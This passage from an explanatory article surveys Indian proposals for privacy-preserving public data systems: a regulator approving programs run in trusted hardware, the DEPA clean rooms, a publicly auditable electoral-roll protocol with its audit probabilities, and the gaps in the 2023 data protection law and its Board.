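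In place of such claims, they proposed that a regulator first write down a system's "ideal functionality", a precise description of what the system would reveal even if its security were perfect. For example, a doctor has to see the patient's record and might gossip about it. A researcher might combine permitted statistics with other data to identify someone, and an administrative error might deny a patient treatment. The regulator would decide whether these unavoidable risks were acceptable. Engineers would then have to prove mathematically that the real system added no other risks, or document the gaps.

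This would give judges the kind of specification that Banerjee had found missing in the Aadhaar case. In *Privacy-by-Design Architecture*, slides for a June 2020 workshop, the group had already told lawyers and policymakers that they could not balance privacy against public benefit with any precision until public services had operational standards to meet.

The mission kept a feature that the chapter had criticised, a unique 14-digit health identifier. *From infrastructure to impact* (2026) lists it among the main parts of the system. The chapter had warned that a universal health identity would let the state follow a person through every medical transaction, and had suggested different identifiers for different clinics. In February 2024, Banerjee wrote in *Digitalisation, AI and Society* that the mission could transform healthcare, but that questions remained about exactly how it would benefit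 the public.

### Weaknesses of the design

Like the 2018 proposal, the design fails if the regulator and the data controller collude. If a health ministry wanted a list of patients with a certain illness and the regulator approved the program, the system would provide the list. Agrawal and colleagues offer partial safeguards. Several regulators control different parts of the welfare-payment system, although the banks' regulators are internal to the banks and so hardly independent. The regulator's own software would also run as a trusted executable so that its staff could not steal the keys, but this doesn't help if the regulator itself approves a bad program. Publishing the programs would at least allow outsiders to notice a bad one.

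Approval also remains largely manual. Software can handle narrow tasks, such as checking that a program encrypts its outputs correctly, but the regulator still has to judge whether the processing is legitimate. In the 2021 chapter, the authors wrote that the state must build the capacity to do so and that "there is really no alternative".

Once data reach a screen, someone can photograph them. The 2020 paper suggests techniques used to protect films and music, which can send encrypted data directly to the display, but acknowledges that they won't stop a camera. It argues that such copying is manual and unsuited to large-scale attacks. This is a good answer to mass surveillance, but it does little for the man who wants a job at the delivery company, since a single photograph of his record could keep him from being hired.

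Trusted hardware also has known weaknesses. Researchers have shown that enclaves can leak secrets through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its pattern of memory use. Users also have to trust the manufacturer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged both problems in 2020. In the chapter, they also conceded that perfectly tamper-proof programs may be impossible, and said designers should therefore document the remaining vulnerabilities and consider them when judging whether a system is proportionate.

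The group built no prototype and gave no performance figures for the complete system. They described the paper as an exploration of possible designs and left large-scale tests of speed and usability to later work. Speed matters because a doctor cannot open a record until the regulator's computer responds. The chapter lists server failures and poor internet connections among the ordinary ways digital systems deny people services, and an online regulator adds another point where this can happen.

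### Similar hardware in use

In 2020, SGX protected only the main processor, while most large AI programs run on graphics processors (GPUs). Agrawal and colleagues could cite only a research proposal for protecting GPUs. Commercial hardware has since added this protection. *DEPA Private Inferencing*, from iSPIRT, an Indian technology foundation run largely by volunteers, describes a system that can use protected environments on Intel, AMD and ARM processors and on NVIDIA GPUs. It reports that most cloud platforms now offer such environments. DEPA, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, is a framework for sharing data between institutions.

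Under the first version of DEPA, a customer could consent to a bank sending account data to a lender for a stated purpose. But iSPIRT acknowledges that neither the customer nor the bank could then see what the lender did with the data. Trusted executables were meant to solve this problem. The newer version of DEPA sends encrypted data into a "clean room", a protected environment where the recipient's program can process the data and return only a result in an agreed format.

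In the first deployment, a financial technology company asks a bank whether a customer already has an account there. The bank's clean room answers yes or no, and the bank cannot see or keep the customer's details. iSPIRT reports more than two million such checks in the first two weeks, with 99% taking less than a tenth of a second. The result suggests that attested hardware is fast enough for simple queries at scale. It is weaker evidence about a hospital system in which a regulator must check consent, identity and data type for every record.

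DEPA handles keys in much the same way as the 2020 design. A separate service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases a decryption key only after remote attestation shows that the clean room is running approved code. Releasing keys after attestation is a common way to use such hardware, so the resemblance is not evidence that Banerjee's group influenced DEPA.

The main difference is who gives the approval. Samyog, a non-profit self-regulatory organisation and not an independent state regulator, approves the clean-room code and runs the key service. According to iSPIRT, the bank brings its own AI model. Under the 2020 design, a regulator would audit the model as well as the code, including for discrimination by the model.

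A related system for training AI models combines clean rooms with electronic contracts and differential privacy. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*, organisations called Data Collabs would arrange the training projects and take responsibility for compliance. They are not regulators, and most would probably be run for profit. They would follow standards set by a self-regulatory body and a technical body.

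India's IT ministry launched a handbook for this system on 31 October 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). According to Abrar's *India's DEPA Framework* (2026), the system would let start-ups, researchers and companies train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies. When a public agency supplies the data, the controller is part of the state, and a self-regulatory body may find it harder to refuse a ministry than a bank.

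## 2021–2026: Auditable electoral rolls and the data protection law

An electoral roll is harder to protect than hospital records because everyone is supposed to be able to read it. India's 1960 rules make the roll public so that anyone can check it for dead people, duplicates or missing neighbours and object before polling day. But political parties can also use it to find out where each voter lives and, often, to guess a voter's religion from their name. In *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls*, Agrawal, Jhanwar and colleagues (2024) cite a claim by Britain's Conservative Party that it could predict who would vote for it with 82% success, using software that tracked voters on more than 400 characteristics.

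If the margin in a constituency is 1%, such a party can change the result by influencing slightly more than 1% of voters, or by tampering with as many entries on the roll. In *Election Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2021*, Banerjee and Sharma (2021) thought it far easier to win an election by analysing the roll than by attacking the electronic voting process.

### A bulletin board in place of a blockchain

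In 2020 and 2021, Indian newspapers reported that the Election Commission, the independent body that runs elections, was considering blockchain technology. A blockchain is a record of which many participants keep identical copies. They follow a fixed procedure to agree on each addition, and nobody can alter old entries as long as most participants are honest.

Agrawal, Sharma and Banerjee (2021), in *Blockchain vs Public Bulletin Board for Integrity of Elections and Electoral Rolls*, objected that the Commission alone decides who is on the roll, so the participants have nothing to agree on. If their agreement merely repeats the Commission's decisions, the public still has to trust the Commission. Banerjee and Sharma (2022), in *Blockchain and prudence*, added that a blockchain keeps nothing secret without ordinary encryption.

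The group wanted to keep only the useful part, a public bulletin board to which officials can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. Agrawal, Sharma and Banerjee (2021), in *Unsuitability of internet voting, and blockchain vs public bulletin board*, explain how to build one. Each entry contains a message m, a time T, the writer's identity W and a hash h, which also depends on the previous entry's hash:

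hᵢ = H(mᵢ · Tᵢ · Wᵢ · hᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = 0

H is a public hash function, and the dots mean that the items are joined into one string. If someone deletes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches the earlier entries. The writer signs each hash, and the keeper of the board countersigns it. If the Commission were both writer and keeper, it could rebuild the whole chain, so the authors recommend an independent keeper. Without one, outsiders would have to read the board regularly to notice a change.

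Each constituency would have two boards. One would hold the roll, with each deletion recorded as a new entry that points back to the old one. The other would hold every application and request for deletion, with the officials' reasons. Applicants would receive digitally signed receipts, and a receipt without a matching entry would show that the Commission had ignored an application.

The proposal was weaker on privacy. Officials could publish hashes in place of the entries and show the originals only to authorised auditors. But names and addresses are easy to guess, so a party could hash likely combinations and look for matches, unless officials added a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. Even then, the auditors would see the whole roll.

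Blockchain electoral rolls still have supporters. The Hitavada's *Deciphering how blockchain electoral roles can secure every vote* (2025) proposes a blockchain roll that would be linked to Aadhaar and updated automatically from municipal records of births, deaths and migration. Making the record unalterable would not help a voter whom a clerk had wrongly entered as dead.

### The objection to linking Aadhaar

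In December 2021, Parliament passed a law that lets registration officers ask voters for their Aadhaar numbers. Its stated aim was to stop people from enrolling more than once, according to JURIST's *India parliament approves law linking electoral roll to digital identity database* (2021). In *Changes To India's Election Laws*, former chief election commissioner Quraishi considered the reform innocuous and legitimate but thought that rushing it through had raised doubts.

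Banerjee and Sharma objected to the reform itself as well as the rush. Aadhaar is not proof of citizenship, since a foreigner can qualify after 182 days in India. Officials had said it was not proof of address either. Election officers visit homes to enrol voters, while Aadhaar enrolment relies mainly on documents. No public audit showed how well UIDAI detected duplicates. Officials in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana had also reportedly removed many voters from the rolls without proper checks after an earlier attempt to link the rolls to Aadhaar.

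Their main objection was that the Commission is independent, while the government controls UIDAI. The government also pays welfare through Aadhaar, so a link to the roll could give it a direct way to influence voters. The link would also make profiling easier, because so many databases share the Aadhaar number.

These are good reasons not to delete voters because of an Aadhaar mismatch, but they don't provide another way to find duplicates. The group's own design for an electoral roll later turned out to need an identity system much like Aadhaar.

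### The 2024 design for an electoral roll

Agrawal and colleagues assume that any official may be corrupt. Officials might refuse eligible applicants, delete voters, add fictitious ones or register someone twice. On polling day, they might turn people away or cast ballots for those who stayed at home. Outsiders might profile voters, or find out who voted and use this to frighten people into abstaining.

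The paper defines security as soundness and privacy. Soundness means that if fraud exceeds a given size, the audits have at most a small probability ε of passing, even if every official and server is corrupt. Privacy means that an attacker gains at most a small advantage δ in guessing, for example, which of two addresses a voter registered with. The definition allows the details of a few random voters to leak, since these are of little use to a campaign. Voters must also be "bare-handed", meaning they need no secret key or device of their own.

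The protocol works as follows:

1. Several servers create a joint encryption key. They can decrypt something only if all of them cooperate, so a single server can also halt the process by refusing.
2. A voter gives a registration officer an identity number, such as an Aadhaar number, and details such as age and address. The officer takes a photograph and issues a random voting number on a paper receipt. On a public bulletin board, the officer posts the identity number openly and everything else in encrypted form.
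3. After registration closes, each server shuffles and re-encrypts the entries, and proves in zero knowledge that it has not added, dropped or changed any. The servers then decrypt only the voting numbers and neighbourhoods. The result is the electoral roll. Outsiders cannot match it to the identity numbers as long as one server keeps its shuffle secret.
4. An eligibility officer for each neighbourhood sees the details and photographs of its applicants, checks them, and posts a decision beside each voting number.
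5. On polling day, the voter presents the voting number. The polling officer compares the voter's face with the registered photograph, takes a new one, and posts it in encrypted form with the encrypted vote. For absent voters, the officer posts dummy votes that look the same, so the board does not show who voted.

| Who | What they can see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Applicants' identity numbers and, in a separate list, voting numbers, neighbourhoods, approvals and encrypted votes | That no number appears twice and that the servers shuffled correctly |
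| A voter | Their own receipts | That their application and vote reached the board |
| An auditor, for example from a political party | Details and photographs of a small random sample | That these people are eligible and that those with a recorded vote came to the booth |
| Officers | Details of the people they register, assess or admit to vote | Identity and eligibility |

A hash function picks the sample, so auditors cannot choose whom to inspect, and repeated audits open the same entries. Nobody outside the system sees the complete roll with names and addresses. However, every applicant's identity number is public, which could expose people to pressure not to register. The authors suggest that officers could hide who applied by posting dummy applications for everyone else in the identity system.

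### How a refused voter can prove it

Checking a sample of entries cannot show that someone is missing, because a person an officer turned away has no entry. The protocol therefore requires officers to give everyone a receipt, including those they refuse.

If an officer falsely tells a woman that she has already registered, her receipt must show the photograph from the supposed earlier registration, taken in the official setting, such as with a particular placard. The officer cannot produce this photograph because she has never posed for it. Before deciding whether to register her, the officer may photograph her only in a different setting, and she must not accept a refusal once she has posed for the official picture.

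An officer who accepts a voter's application but uploads the wrong data is harder to catch, because the voter cannot check encryption by eye. Her receipt has perforations that divide it into four parts, and she gives an auditor the top, bottom or right half at random. The top half shows her identity number, the bottom half shows her voting number, and the right half lets the auditor check that the encrypted versions agree, so the auditor never sees both numbers. If the officer uploaded false data, at least one of the three checks fails, which gives an audit at least a one-in-three chance of catching it.

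The 2021 proposal relied on digital signatures for its receipts. The later paper drops them because an officer could deliberately issue an invalid signature, which the voter could not check. It uses seals and stamps instead, even though these make false complaints easier.

The security proofs cover voters who register once per election. The paper only sketches an extension for rolls that change over time. Each photograph would show a unique timestamp that also appears on the voter's data, so an officer could not use an old photograph to authorise a change. An append-only board would preserve earlier entries.

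### What a random sample can find

Suppose that 1% of the entries on a roll are false. The probability that a random sample of 300 entries are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample will include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. This probability hardly depends on the size of the roll.

Agrawal and colleagues consider an election with a million voters and a winning margin above 2%. Officials must have added or blocked more than 10,000 votes for fraud to explain the whole margin. Auditors check a random sample of 2,500 each of applications, roll entries, registration receipts and voting receipts.

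Blocked votes are the hardest case. If officials block half of them at registration, one registration receipt in 200 is bad, and an audit recognises a bad one a third of the time. Each check then has a 1 in 600 chance of finding a bad receipt, and the probability that all 2,500 checks fail is (599/600)²⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. The paper squares this figure to cover both registration and polling, then doubles it to allow for added votes, which gives a bound just under 0.0005. Each voter has four 0.25% chances of being sampled, so the audits expose at most about 1% of voters.

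The guarantee is much weaker in a close election. With a margin of 0.2%, the same formula gives a probability of up to 87% that fraud goes undetected. Restoring the original guarantee would take about ten times as many checks and expose nearly 10% of voters.

The audit is also likely to miss small local frauds. If an officer blocked 50 registrations in one district, the sample of 2,500 registration receipts would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. The victims could still have their own receipts audited, but only if they knew something was wrong. Auditors could take a separate sample in each district, but this would require more home visits. No audit of receipts would find homeless people whom nobody had tried to enrol, a problem that the 2021 proposal left to local officials and communities.

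### Who still has to be trusted

The audits do not require anyone to trust the officers or servers, but they rely on photographs that are hard to fake and faces that people can tell apart. They also assume that the identity system never gives one person two numbers. Someone with two Aadhaar numbers could register twice, and both registrations could pass every check. *Taming the Elephant* (Agrawal, 2024) acknowledges that the public cannot verify how Aadhaar removes duplicates and calls solving this "the next big challenge". The design answers Banerjee and Sharma's worry about profiling, because the voting number does not reveal the Aadhaar number, but it still relies on an unaudited government database, which also worried them.

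Privacy also depends on the officers and on at least one honest server. The authors argue that officers who break the protocol risk failing an audit, but an officer who copies a neighbourhood's details for a party leaves no trace on the board. Unlike the group's 2020 design, this one does not confine the data to trusted executables. It makes the whole roll difficult to obtain at once but offers much less protection against a local insider.

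The group implemented the cryptography and published the code. Preparing a roll of a million voters takes the auditor and each server about 15 hours on a single processor core, which the group expects parallel processing to cut to under an hour. Registration and voting take almost no computing time. The test used dummy substitutes for face matching and home visits, so these figures show that the computation is practical but give little indication of what the audits would cost to run.

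### Traceable mixnets

Servers that shuffle encrypted entries in this way form a mixnet. An ordinary mixnet hides every link between its input and output, which is a problem when auditors need to trace an error. Agrawal, Nakarmi and colleagues (2023), in *Traceable mixnets*, let the servers prove answers to two kinds of question without revealing anything else:

- Does this encrypted input contain one of these outputs?
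- Did this output come from one of these encrypted inputs?

For example, the servers could prove that a disputed vote came from a certain polling booth without revealing whose it was.

Each server produced proofs 43 times faster for the first kind of question, and 9 times faster for the second, than with an existing method designed for a single prover. The technique suits large batches of questions that servers can answer offline, but not live queries. Somebody also has to decide which questions to allow, because answers that are harmless individually can identify a person when combined. The electoral-roll protocol uses ordinary proofs of shuffling and opens random entries, rather than using traceable mixnets.

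### Banerjee's criticism of the data protection bill

The data protection law that Banerjee had hoped would set technical standards came five years after the Srikrishna committee's report. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses legislation, records that the government introduced a bill in 2019, withdrew it in August 2022 and published a new draft that November. In July 2023, as the cabinet approved the bill, Banerjee (2023) criticised the 2022 draft in *Gaps in data protection*.

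Banerjee read the draft as allowing any use of data that no law expressly forbade, whereas the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment required state intrusions on privacy to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The draft called for "reasonable efforts" and "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which he thought too vague to determine whether a system was the least intrusive available. It set no standards for anonymisation, encryption or access control, and did not address bias in AI systems. It also treated people as having consented when the state gave them a service or benefit.

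The final law and its rules met some of these objections. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act replaced deemed consent with a list of "legitimate uses" that need no consent. JURIST's *India's Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023) describes this list as an exception to the Act's basic principle. The 2025 Rules require encryption or similar protection, access controls and logs, but not an independent body's approval of programs before they can read personal data.

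In the February 2024 discussion paper *Digitalisation, AI and Society*, Banerjee set out what planners should do before building such systems. They should first analyse each intended use. For an identity check, this means measuring how often it accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, and working out what happens to those it rejects. Next, they should state a threat model, including the risks that would remain even with perfect security, and say whom the public has to trust. Finally, they should test whether AI programs deliver what their designers promise and whether others can reproduce the results. According to the paper, researchers still lack good methods for much of this, including for testing AI systems for fairness. The paper also lists private but verifiable electoral rolls as an open problem, along with land and tax records.

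### The Data Protection Board and the online regulator

The Act creates a Data Protection Board, which investigates breaches and imposes penalties afterwards. The online regulator Banerjee proposed in 2018 would instead rule on requests for data in advance. The Act also provides for data audits, which a government order clarified in 2026, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Audits may deter misuse, but they cannot be used to refuse a request for data.

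Under section 17, the central government may also exempt any state body from the entire Act on grounds such as national security and public order. Srikrishna, whose committee had wanted the law to bind the government, said the proposed exemptions caused him "great concern", according to IAPP's *Retired Indian Supreme Court justice has great concern over government exemptions* (2023).

The government argues that some work cannot wait for consent. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who introduced the bill, gave the examples of rescuing people after an earthquake and investigating a suspect. These are good reasons to act without consent, though the Act already lists disasters among its legitimate uses, but weaker reasons to exempt a whole agency from duties such as keeping data secure. The regulator Banerjee proposes could approve an urgent or secret search without asking the person concerned, and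 both sides would still have a record of it.

The Board's independence is also in doubt. Informist's *Government notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025) reports that the central government appoints the Board's members and sets up the committee that selects its chairperson. Siddiqui (2026) argues in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* that creating a regulator by law does not guarantee its independence. The problem is most serious when the Board has to judge a ministry.

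Most of the law is not yet in force. Parliament enacted it on 11 August 2023, and the government notified the Rules on 14 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. The rules that set up the Board took effect at once, while those on notices to the public and most other duties take effect 18 months after publication, according to Taxscan's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for these duties and for penalties.

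In May 2026, the government invited applications for the chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board of India. By 14 November, it had not completed any of the appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).
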